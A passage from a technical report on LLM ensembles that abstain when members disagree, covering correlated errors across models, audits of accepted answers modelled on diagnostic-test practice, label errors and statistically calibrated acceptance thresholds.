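AutoTrust gave the same answer to all eight identical prompts on every question. An ensemble made this way would never abstain, so it would have the same error rate as a single answer despite needing eight answers per question. Reordering produced some disagreement and reduced shared errors from 52% of all questions to 27%, but the ensemble then rejected more than a third of the questions, and 42% of the remaining answers were still wrong.

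Reordering added much less for the six ordinary language models tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It increased the share of questions with conflicting answers by 2 to 7 percentage points, compared with 26 for Jev. The six models' answers already varied when the prompt stayed the same, so an operator who samples such a model at random gets most of the variation that reordering would provide.

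The six language models were wrong on 18–22% of the answers they gave in all eight orders, but their coverage ranged from 35% to 81%. GLM-5.3-Flash had the lowest error rate, 17.8%, and the lowest coverage. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest of both, with 21.5% of its unanimous answers wrong. Despite its lower error rate, GLM would be the wrong choice if the operator needs more than 35% of the questions answered. GLM's answers often varied even on identical prompts, so only questions on which its answer was very stable passed the filter. GPT-6.1-sol might be more accurate than GLM on an equally small set of questions, but the operator can't use the vote count to select that set.

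Question difficulty had a larger effect than the choice between repetition and reordering. On 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, the two versions of Jev each gave the same answer under all eight orderings for 86–88% of them, and 8–9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On the law and graduate-level questions, more than a third of the same ensembles' unanimous answers were wrong.

### Models from different developers

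Separate models do not share weights, so their mistakes should have less in common than those of repeated runs of one model. In Liu's study, the average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. As a rough guide, by his formula, four members that are each right 90% of the time would all err on 5.2%, 3.2% and 2.7% of questions respectively. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using different models, even if they belong to the same family.

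The largest comparison of separate models is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used models' answers to standard tests, published on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard provided 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and Stanford's Helm provided 71 models and about 14,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers were the same on questions both got wrong.

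When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Some pairs made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two, and an operator who chose them because they had different makers would have gained almost no protection against errors.

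Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each characteristic of a pair of models affects the rate at which they give the same wrong answer, holding the other characteristics fixed. On the Hugging Face data, having the same maker raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also gave matching wrong answers more often. On Helm, the regression predicts a rate about 13.5 points higher if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 2.2 points higher if they have the same maker.

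An operator who combines the most accurate models available should therefore expect their mistakes to coincide more often than those of an average pair of models. Weaker members would not necessarily be better, because accurate models make fewer mistakes. Part of the pattern may also come from the questions, since the mistakes that two excellent models share are likely to fall on unusually hard questions or questions with faulty answer keys.

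Smaller studies of recent models suggest the same thing. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (71%). The expected share was 38%, given how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could more easily be chance.

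#### When voting fails but abstention works

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one model missed, it overstates the agreement, since a single wrong model always matches itself. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote failed on about 14% of questions that some model had answered correctly.

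Manrique and colleagues conclude that improvements must come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus. That is reasonable for a system that must answer every question, but their figures are more favourable to abstention. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on 5. Even if the models chose the same wrong option on all 5, only 5 of the 100 unanimous answers would be wrong, an error rate about half of Gemini's on the full set.

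The fifteen-model ensemble would answer less than a third of the questions, though, and Gemini might also do better than 5% on the third that are easiest for it. The result shows that a high rate of matching wrong answers does not necessarily produce many unanimous mistakes, because fifteen models can share an error only if all of them are wrong, and on most questions at least one was right.

The same paper finds that models group by ability more than by maker. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 gave answers closer to Gemini's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the grouping is based on all agreement, including agreement on right answers. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions must agree on at least 80%, however different their mistakes are. The grouping is therefore poor evidence of which models fail together, and an operator choosing members should compare their wrong answers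 separately.

#### Looking for differences without an answer key

Counting shared mistakes requires labelled questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a way to compare models without labels. Tieman and Markou collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses together. If the responses share many patterns, the program can use one response to shorten the other.

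Let *C*(*x*) be the compressed length of response *x*, and *C*(*xy*) the compressed length of the two responses joined together. The distance between them is

(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

If each response compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,500, the distance is 0.5. Two responses can also seem close just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled distances did not explain.

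They then tested all the models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance. Pairs with the most similar responses averaged 0.167, and pairs with the most different responses averaged 0.086. Differences in the *meaning* of the responses had almost no relationship with shared mistakes, as pairs at the two extremes averaged 0.141 and 0.139.

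The compression measure could help an operator shorten a long list of candidates, but it cannot replace a labelled test. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, its rank correlation with shared mistakes was −0.22, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank between pairs. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance. The study compares models only in pairs, so it does not show how well the measure would predict unanimous mistakes in a larger ensemble.

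### Panels of judges

Judges from different developers share mistakes too, as the error correlation of about 0.39 in Zhou and Lin's fact-checking panel showed.

A judge can also share mistakes with the model it evaluates. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. If both models choose the same wrong option, the judge marks it as correct. The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

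If a system uses another model as a judge to confirm agreed answers, a judge from the same family as the ensemble's members will tend to approve the mistakes they share. Choosing a judge from a different family reduces the problem, but errors are correlated enough across families that the operator should measure how many of the ensemble's known shared errors the judge approves.

### Voting before members confer

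Even a well-chosen ensemble is a poor check if its members see each other's answers before they vote. In the medical system that Wang and colleagues studied, the prompt from the second round on includes the previous round's answers, sorted by confidence, and any documents the system has retrieved. It also contains a warning that the answers may be wrong, but this is followed by a request for a response "towards lower entropy", which amounts to an instruction to converge.

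The answers were wrong for 13.4% of the MedQA questions that reached unanimity in the first round and 58.2% of those that took until the fourth, even though the final vote was unanimous in both cases.

These figures do not prove that conferring caused the extra errors. Hard questions are more likely to cause disagreement and so take more rounds, and they would have a higher error rate anyway. Conferring may correct some answers but also weaken disagreement as a warning of error.

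Suppose an ensemble votes on 100 questions. It is unanimous on 70, of which 5 are wrong, and its majority is wrong on 15 of the other 30, for a total of 20 errors. After the members discuss every question, they are unanimous on all 100 and wrong on 16. Discussion has removed 4 errors, but the number of unanimous errors has risen from 5 to 16, and the error rate of unanimous answers from 7% to 16%. The final vote also no longer shows which 30 questions first split the members, and those questions included 15 of the original 20 errors.

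A system can keep the benefits of discussion if it records the members' first vote and uses it to decide which inputs to accept. The members can then discuss the inputs they disagreed on. The error rate of their revised answers needs to be measured separately, because agreement after discussion is not comparable with agreement before it.

### Comparing candidate ensembles

Published error rates are a poor basis for choosing between designs, because they come from different questions, acceptance rules and levels of coverage. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of its high-agreement answers, which covered 77% of the questions. Liu's four-model panel was wrong on 23% of its unanimous answers, which covered only 13%. Because coverage differed so much, the panel's lower error rate is not strong evidence for using different models. When the panel needed only three votes out of four, its coverage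 and error rate both rose to 31%.

Another pair of figures suggests the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the four models in Liu's panel. When Ding sampled it alone ten times, it was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, slightly less often than the panel. But Liu's version of the test was probably harder, so this does not show that the other three models were useless either.

A fair comparison tests every candidate on the same labelled questions, with the same rule for matching answers, and compares error rates at similar coverage. Few published comparisons do this. Ding's test of step-by-step reasoning comes close, since coverage was 59% with and without it. Althoubi's test also comes close, since it changes only the reasoning setting. The comparison of six language models across eight orderings uses the same questions but does not match coverage, so its error rates can't be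 used to rank the models.

An operator who already has an ensemble can test a possible new member on the questions where the current members agree. Suppose they are unanimous on *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones. The new member gives the same answer on a share *r* of the right ones and a share *w* of the wrong ones. If the system still requires unanimity, its new error rate is

*wW* / (*wW* + *rR*).

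This is lower than the old rate whenever *w* < *r*, that is, whenever the new member repeats the ensemble's wrong answers less often than its right ones.

A hypothetical ensemble gives 1,000 unanimous answers, 100 of them wrong, and there are two candidates for a new member. Candidate A is an accurate model from the same family as the existing members, and candidate B is a less accurate model from a different family.

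| | Confirms right answers (*r*) | Repeats wrong answers (*w*) | Answers still accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ensemble | – | – | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| With candidate A | 98% | 90% | 972 | 90 | 9.3% |
| With candidate B | 85% | 50% | 815 | 50 | 6.1% |

Candidate B removes five times as many errors as A, but it also makes the system reject 117 more correct answers, about three for each additional error it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake. If reviews are cheap, B is the better choice, although a ranking by accuracy alone would favor A.

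This test needs labels only for the inputs on which the current members agree, since a new member cannot make a split vote unanimous. It also needs enough unanimous errors to estimate *w*. If the current members have made only 10 unanimous errors and a candidate repeats 5 of them, it might repeat anywhere from about 20% to 80% of such errors over many more questions.

Ten candidate models can form 120 ensembles of three, and the one with the lowest measured error rate will usually be ahead partly by luck. The operator should therefore choose the members on one set of labelled inputs and measure the chosen ensemble's error rate on another.

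## Auditing the inputs the ensemble accepts

Measuring an ensemble's error rate requires labelled inputs. A system in operation already collects some, because a reviewer decides the answer whenever the system escalates an input. But reviewers never see the inputs it accepts, so an operator cannot use these labels to judge the whole system or to tell whether it has released no shared errors or thousands.

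Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, show how many errors a review of only the rejected answers can miss. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of finance questions, for instance with paraphrased wording or reordered options, and scored how consistent the answers were. At a common threshold, a filter on consistency accepts 89.7% of their 23,170 cases. A reviewer who checked every rejected answer would find 801 errors, a rate of 34%. The accepted answers contain another 1,213 errors, or 60% of the total. Their error rate is lower, at 5.8%, but the reviewer could not determine it from the rejected answers.

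### Identical votes, different error rates

In the earlier example, three models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, agree on 800 and split on 200. Reviewers check all 200 split votes and find that the majority was wrong on 60. The table shows two situations that fit these facts.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 800 | 800 |
| Split votes | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong majorities among split votes | 60 | 60 |
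| Wrong answers among unanimous votes | 8 | 160 |
| Shared-error rate (*u*) | 0.8% | 16% |
| Error floor (*u*/*c*) | 1% | 20% |

The operator knows only the first three rows, which are the same in both situations. Assuming that each model is right more often than not does little to narrow the range. On average, a model is wrong on about 87 of the split questions, so the models could share more than 400 errors and still be right on over half of all questions.

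Statistical models can turn votes into a single estimate by adding an assumption, such as that the three models err independently and equally often. Under that assumption, a disagreement rate of 20% implies that each model is wrong on 7.2% of questions and that all three are wrong on 0.04%. That is less than one shared error in 1,000 questions, compared with 8 in situation A and 160 in situation B.

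If the members' errors were independent, about 14 of the split votes would have wrong majorities, but the reviewers found 60. That counts against independence, but ruling it out does not tell the operator which other assumption to use. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends reporting results under a variety of models. For an ensemble, the range of estimates could easily be too wide to act on.

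### What happened in diagnostic testing

Medical laboratories have already tried to measure a test's accuracy by checking only the cases where it disagrees with another test. DNA amplification tests can detect chlamydia infections that cell culture, the older method, misses. When the new test is positive and the culture is negative, either could be wrong. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) describe the usual response, called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The laboratory runs a further test on these specimens, reclassifies a person as infected if that test is also positive, and recalculates the new test's accuracy.

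The FDA's guidance uses a hypothetical example of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition, to illustrate the problem. The last two columns of the table show who actually has the condition, which the laboratory does not know.

| New test | Older test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
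| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests disagree on nine people. A perfect third test shows that the new test was right about eight of them and the older test about one. If the laboratory corrects those eight mistakes by the older test and assumes that both tests are right wherever they agree, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 cases, a sensitivity of 97.8%. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86.3%.

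The two tests agreed on 211 people and were both wrong about seven of them, six of whom had the condition. The new test made eight mistakes, and the laboratory found one of them. If the two tests formed an ensemble, *u* would be 7/220, or 3.2%, and *u*/*c* would be 7/211, or 3.3%. Neither number can be estimated from the nine retested specimens, even though the third test is perfect.

This kind of revision can only increase the apparent agreement between the two tests, because it moves people from disagreement to agreement and never the other way. In the example, apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA points out that it would also rise if the laboratory settled each disagreement by tossing a coin.

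In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1999) used a typical published example to show that the overestimate could be large enough to matter clinically. He also objected on principle, because the method uses the new test's own result to help decide who is infected. Critics and defenders of the method disagreed partly about whether it was at least better than treating culture as the truth. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) showed that neither approach always gives the less biased estimate. Which one does depends on how often the new test agrees with the older test when the older test is wrong, and retesting the disagreements reveals only part of that.

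Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001), in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*, noted that existing accuracy figures might be biased because studies had run confirmatory tests only on positive results that culture contradicted. A later review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), says that statisticians typically advise against this practice.

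It has not disappeared, however. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compares two tests for respiratory viruses. The laboratory retested the specimens on which they disagreed for four viruses, then judged both tests against the result that two of the three methods supported. Where the first two tests agreed, their result already had a majority, so any mistake they shared counted as correct.

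### An audit procedure

Hawkins and colleagues developed a remedy that they credit to Meier, which is to run the third test on a random sample of the specimens where the first two tests agree, as well as on the disagreements. The FDA likewise says that an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the agreed cases. For an ensemble that accepts only unanimous answers, the procedure is as follows:

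1. Fix the members, the matching rule and the acceptance rule, and decide how many answers to check.
2. Draw that number of accepted inputs at random from the system's log.
3. Have someone label each input from evidence that the members did not use, without seeing the ensemble's answer.
4. Count the errors and calculate an interval for *u*/*c*.
5. Multiply the estimate and both ends of the interval by coverage to get *u*.

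Coverage comes from the log, which records how many inputs the system accepted and escalated, and needs no labels.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 accepted answers from a system with a coverage of 0.8 and finds 15 errors. The estimate of *u*/*c* is 15/300, or 5%, and the 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 2.8% to 8.1%. If the true rate were 2.8%, an audit of this size would find 15 or more errors 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.1%, the audit would find 15 or fewer 2.5% of the time. Multiplying the estimate and the interval by the coverage gives 4% for *u*, with an interval of 2.3% to 6.5%.

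The audit report should include both numbers and the counts behind them. The FDA recommends giving results as fractions as well as percentages. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova propose that anyone who relies on a consistency filter should publish the error rate of the answers the filter accepts.

If the system also accepts some split votes, the auditor should sample the unanimous answers separately from the other accepted answers. A single mixed sample would give an estimate of the selective risk of the whole accepted set, but it might contain too few unanimous answers to estimate *u*/*c* well. Separate samples can also reduce the number of checks needed. In a hypothetical example, Hawkins and colleagues divide 3,000 specimens into four groups by their results on two tests, and run the expensive third test on 200 from each group. These 800 checks measure the new test's sensitivity as precisely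 as about 1,450 checks on specimens drawn without regard to group.

#### Drawing at random

The audit sample has to come from everything the system accepts. Customer complaints are a poor substitute because customers notice only some kinds of error, and a benchmark may have a different mix of questions from real traffic. Leaving out inputs that are hard to label also biases the result. The FDA warns of a similar problem, which it calls spectrum bias, where dropping difficult cases makes a diagnostic test look better than it will be in use.

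An auditor may be unable to judge some answers even after careful work. The FDA suggests reporting two sets of figures for unclear test results, and an auditor can do the same. If 6 of 300 answers are wrong and another 9 cannot be judged, the error rate is 2% when those 9 count as right and 5% when they count as wrong.

An exact binomial interval also assumes that the auditor drew each input independently. Checking every accepted input from one customer or one afternoon breaks this assumption, because a single recurring misunderstanding could cause most of the errors. The 23,170 cases in Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's study have this weakness because they come from 800 questions, each repeated in many versions and settings. They therefore carry much less information than 23,170 different questions would.

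The audit result holds only for the mix of inputs in the log. In another version of its example, the FDA keeps both tests the same but quadruples the number of people without the condition. Agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, and the error rate among agreed results falls from 3.3% to 1.4%. A change in the mix could also raise the error rate, so an old audit becomes less reliable as the mix changes.

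#### Labelling by a separate route

An auditor who relies on the same sources as the ensemble members will repeat some of their mistakes. Suppose 5% of accepted answers are wrong because a widely copied web page gives an outdated drug dose, and the labeller checks six in ten of those answers against that page. The labeller will mark those answers correct, so the measured error rate will be about 2%. Checking more answers will narrow the confidence interval but won't move the estimate closer to 5%.

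The best way to check an accepted answer separately depends on the task. For a calculation, a program might work directly from the original data. For a question about a contract, a lawyer could read the contract without the summary that the ensemble members received. Another language model is a weaker check because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Labellers should also work without seeing the ensemble's answer. If they see it first, they may accept it whenever it looks plausible, which would hide the errors the audit is meant to find. The FDA similarly recommends that test makers who have to construct their own standard of truth do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before collecting any specimens.

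### How many answers to check

If an audit of *n* answers finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 checks the bound is about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000. (These are one-sided bounds, which suit an operator who only wants to rule out a high error rate. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 1.2% after 300 clean checks.)

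A small audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, 100 checks have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finding no errors.

Each error the auditor finds raises the number of checks needed for the same bound.

| Upper bound on *u*/*c* | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 checks | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
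| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The smallest sample that could establish a bound is usually too small to rely on. Suppose the true error rate is 0.5% and the operator wants to show that it is below 1%. An audit of 299 answers succeeds only if it finds no errors, which happens 22% of the time. An audit of 2,000 answers can find up to 12 errors and still succeed, which raises the chance of success to 79%.

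Choosing the sample size in advance also removes the temptation to keep sampling until the result looks good. If the first 299 answers contain an error and the next 299 do not, reporting only the second batch would be misleading. Using the labels to choose among several acceptance rules requires similar care and a separate statistical test.

The sample size barely depends on how many answers the system gives, so auditing ten million accepted answers takes about as many checks as auditing 100,000. The number of checks grows with the number of separate claims the operator wants to make. Showing that the error rate is below 1% for each of ten kinds of question takes at least 2,990 checks, since each kind needs its own sample.

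Establishing a very low bound also requires very accurate labels. If the true error rate is 0.5% and the labeller marks 1% of correct answers as wrong, the measured error rate will be about 1.5%, and two thirds of the apparent errors will be labelling mistakes. To establish a bound of 0.1%, an operator therefore has to ensure that fewer than one correct answer in a thousand is marked wrong, which may be harder than finding 3,000 answers to check.

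### Faulty labels among apparent shared errors

Label errors are spread unevenly across levels of agreement in an ensemble. When the answer key is wrong, capable members tend to agree on the right answer, and the grader marks them all wrong. In the scores, this looks the same as a shared error.

Suppose an ensemble answers 1,000 questions and is unanimously right on 80% of them and unanimously wrong on 1%. If the answer key is wrong on 20 questions that are no harder than the rest, the ensemble will be unanimously right on about 16 of them, and all 16 will count as shared errors. Only about 10 shared errors are real, so more than 60% of the apparent ones come from mistakes in the key. This share grows as the ensemble's members improve. If the ensemble were unanimously right on 90% of questions and made only 2 real shared errors, 18 of about 20 apparent shared errors would come from the key.

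Grading programs cause the same problem when they fail to recognise a right answer. This explains two of the six apparent shared errors that Liu inspected on GPQA. One was the titration problem described earlier, and the other was a physics question with several correct options, where the panel answered "1, 2, and 4" and the key had "1, 2, 4".

Liu counts the other four as real errors and traces each to a convention or habit that the models share. In one, all four models linked a faint absorption line to the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, but the answer key gives the cold gas between the stars. In another, they identified the right compound but left out the labels for its three-dimensional arrangement.

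At least one of the four errors is debatable, because the panel gave an energy per mole and the key gives it per gram. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the question specified the units. With four errors among 26 unanimous answers, the exact 95% interval for *u*/*c* runs from 4% to 35%, so even a perfect inspection of these questions would leave the rate very uncertain.

#### Screening for label errors

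When a label is wrong, capable models often agree on a different answer, so some researchers use agreement to find label errors. *Consensus vs. Controversy* (CVPR 2026) compares twelve image classifiers on 50,000 images. It flags an image if at least 80% of the models agree on a class other than the labelled one, with an average confidence of at least 0.6. 2,271 images (4.54%) met these criteria.

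These images are only candidates for mislabelling. According to the paper, they deserve manual review, and some show visually similar classes or several objects, any of which could be a reasonable answer. The screen would also flag every image on which all twelve models made the same confident mistake. Deleting all 2,271 images as mislabelled would therefore remove the most serious shared errors along with the faulty labels, making the measured error rate too low.

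#### Answers on which people disagree

Some tasks have no single right answer to put in the key. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared automatic judges that score essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. The judges were Jev, the model that chooses among candidate answers, and three ordinary language models. From each of seven sets of graded texts, they took the 12 verdicts in which Jev most confidently disagreed with the human label. The language models gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent, they would have matched Jev about half the time.

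This may be weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because the human raters often disagreed. In the six sets with several raters per text, 62 of the 72 confident errors were on items where the raters gave different scores from one another. People often disagree about the quality of a text, so we would need to compare these items with the rest to know whether the raters were unusually divided on them.

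When raters disagree, the label can be somewhat arbitrary. Rao and Callison-Burch used the raters' average score, rounded to the nearest level. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English, 47% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels and were rounded up. Rounding them down would change which verdicts count as errors. But disagreement among raters cannot explain the 10 errors where the raters were unanimous, so those are the best candidates for real shared errors.

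### Adjudicating disputed labels

When the whole ensemble disagrees with the key, deciding which is right requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the original document, a fresh calculation or a specialist's judgment. Accepting the ensemble's answer because its members agree, even if they are strong, would assume that their agreement is reliable, which the audit is meant to test.

The specialist should work out an answer before seeing the ensemble's answer or the key's. The disputed cases can then be sorted into wrong keys, failures of the grading program, questions with more than one defensible answer, and real shared errors. A specialist who cannot decide should say so, and the case should count as undecided, not as a correct answer from the ensemble.

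Correcting the key only where the ensemble disagrees with it would repeat the mistake of discrepant analysis. Each correction turns an apparent error into a right answer, so the measured error rate can only fall. Reviewers never see the cases where the ensemble and the key give the same wrong answer. Liu calls his uncorrected shared-error rate for GPQA a conservative upper bound, but he inspected only the six answers that the grader rejected. The grader accepted the panel's other 20 unanimous answers, and any mistake among those would raise the rate.

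The remedy is again to check a random sample of the answers that match the key. Suppose an ensemble gives 1,000 unanimous answers, of which 960 match the key and 40 do not. Specialists examine all 40 and find that the ensemble was right on 15 and wrong on 25. They also examine a random 240 of the 960 matching answers and find 3 on which the ensemble and the key are both wrong. Each answer in the sample represents four matching answers, so the estimate for all 960 is 12 errors.

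| Method | Estimated errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the key | 40 | 4.0% |
| Correct only the disputed answers | 25 | 2.5% |
| Also check a sample of matching answers | 25 + 12 = 37 | 3.7% |

The corrections in the ensemble's favour nearly cancel the errors hidden by the answer key. But the sample of matching answers is small, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 3 to 35 hidden errors. The total number of errors could therefore be between 28 and 60, and only a larger sample would narrow that range.

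An operator should publish the original error rate next to the adjudicated one, so that readers can see how much the specialists' decisions changed it. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023), a study of a test for infected joints, follows a stricter version of this rule. The laboratories investigated specimens where the new test and the comparison method disagreed and reported what they found, but they left the test's accuracy figures unchanged.

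## Setting an acceptance rule for a required error rate

An audit measures the error rate of an existing acceptance rule, but often the required error rate is set first. For example, a client will tolerate 5% wrong answers, and the operator has to find a rule that meets this limit while answering as many inputs as possible. This requires a calibration sample, a set of inputs with trusted labels.

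An operator who tries every threshold on the calibration sample and keeps the loosest one whose measured error rate is within the limit will favour thresholds whose measured error rates are low by chance. Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration inputs and has a true error rate of 6%. About a third of the time, the ensemble will be wrong on 10 or fewer of those inputs, so the threshold will seem to meet a limit of 5%. Trying several such thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will seem to meet the limit. A dependable rule needs a margin below the limit to allow for this, and the margin has to be wider when the operator tries more thresholds.

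### The 2017 method

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to calculate such a margin for any trained classifier and any confidence score. The operator chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ that the method may fail. The method then sorts the *m* calibration inputs by score and tries a threshold in the middle. If that threshold accepts *n* inputs and *E* of the answers are wrong, the upper bound on its true error rate is the value *b* that solves

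P(Bin(*n*, *b*) ≤ *E*) = δ / *k*,

where Bin(*n*, *b*) is the number of errors in *n* answers that are each wrong with probability *b*. If *b* is below the target, the search moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so *k* = log₂ *m* steps, rounded up, are enough. For 5,000 inputs that is 13. Dividing δ by *k* pays for the extra chances that 13 attempts give to luck.

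Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of images. They used roughly 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing, and set δ to 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the rule accepted 79% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, the rule accepted 96%, and the classifier was wrong on 4.9%.

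However, the bounds in their results seem too tight for such a small δ. At the 1% target, the rule accepted about 3,900 calibration images with about 31 errors, and the reported bound is 0.99%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, a sample of that size would have so few errors about 12% of the time. Their own formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. The test results support the thresholds they chose, but not a 99.9% guarantee.

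The method always returns a rule and its bound, but the bound can be above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv mention in a footnote that this can happen when the score ranks answers badly. An operator therefore has to check that the bound meets the target before using the rule.

### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a more general procedure, which treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis is that the threshold's true error rate exceeds the limit, and the threshold passes only if the labels make that implausible. For an ensemble that may abstain, the steps are these:

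1. Without looking at the labels, choose the limit α, the failure probability δ and a grid of *N* thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration inputs it accepts, *n*, and the wrong answers among them, *E*.
3. Calculate *p* = P(Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *E*), the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α.
4. Pass the threshold if *p* ≤ δ/*N*. This division, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the probability of passing *any* bad threshold below δ.
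5. Use the passing threshold with the highest coverage. If none passes, the system has no rule for that limit.

The 1,000 questions from the earlier three-model example can serve as the calibration sample. The ensemble has two possible rules, so with δ = 0.05 each needs a *p*-value of at most 0.025.

| Rule | Accepted | Wrong | Measured error rate | *p* at a limit of 7% | *p* at a limit of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
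| Answer only if unanimous | 800 | 40 | 5% | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The unanimity rule has a measured error rate of 5%, but the lowest error limit it can pass on this sample is about 6.7%, so it passes at 7% and fails at 6%. A larger sample would bring the lowest passing limit closer to the measured rate.

The test counts every wrong answer that the rule accepts, including errors that members share. It therefore requires neither an assumption that members err independently nor a formula for how question difficulty varies.

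#### Testing in a fixed order

The Bonferroni correction is mild when the score is a vote count, because five members produce at most five levels. It is stricter with a finer score. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested 1,001 thresholds for an image classifier with δ = 0.1, so under this correction each would need a *p*-value below 0.0001.

Fixed-sequence testing is an alternative that doesn't require dividing δ among the thresholds. It tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually strictest first, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ.

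This alternative can stop too soon. The strictest threshold accepts the fewest inputs, and a small sample may fail the test even if every answer is right. In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, the strictest threshold accepts about 18 of 373 unanimous calibration questions. With an error limit of 15%, 18 correct answers out of 18 give a *p*-value of 0.054, so a sequence starting there at δ = 0.05 would end at once. Wang and colleagues chose the grid with the Bonferroni correction because one wrong answer among the highest-scoring questions could end the sequence. Starting the sequence at a looser threshold also helps. Angelopoulos and colleagues, for example, left out any threshold that accepted fewer than 25 calibration inputs.

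### What the guarantee means

A successful test lets the operator state, for example, that with 95% probability the error rate of accepted answers is at most 15%. The 95% refers to the draw of the calibration sample. If many operators each drew their own sample from the same source and followed the procedure, at most 5% of them would get a rule whose true error rate is above 15%. A single operator's rule either meets the limit or does not, and the operator cannot tell which from the sample.

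The 15% limit applies to the average over future inputs. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the loss averaged over the randomness in a single new input, so the guarantee allows a much higher error rate on some kinds of input. It also does not cap the errors in any particular batch. A rule with a true error rate of 14% meets the 15% limit, but it will make more than 15 errors in about a third of batches of 100 answers.

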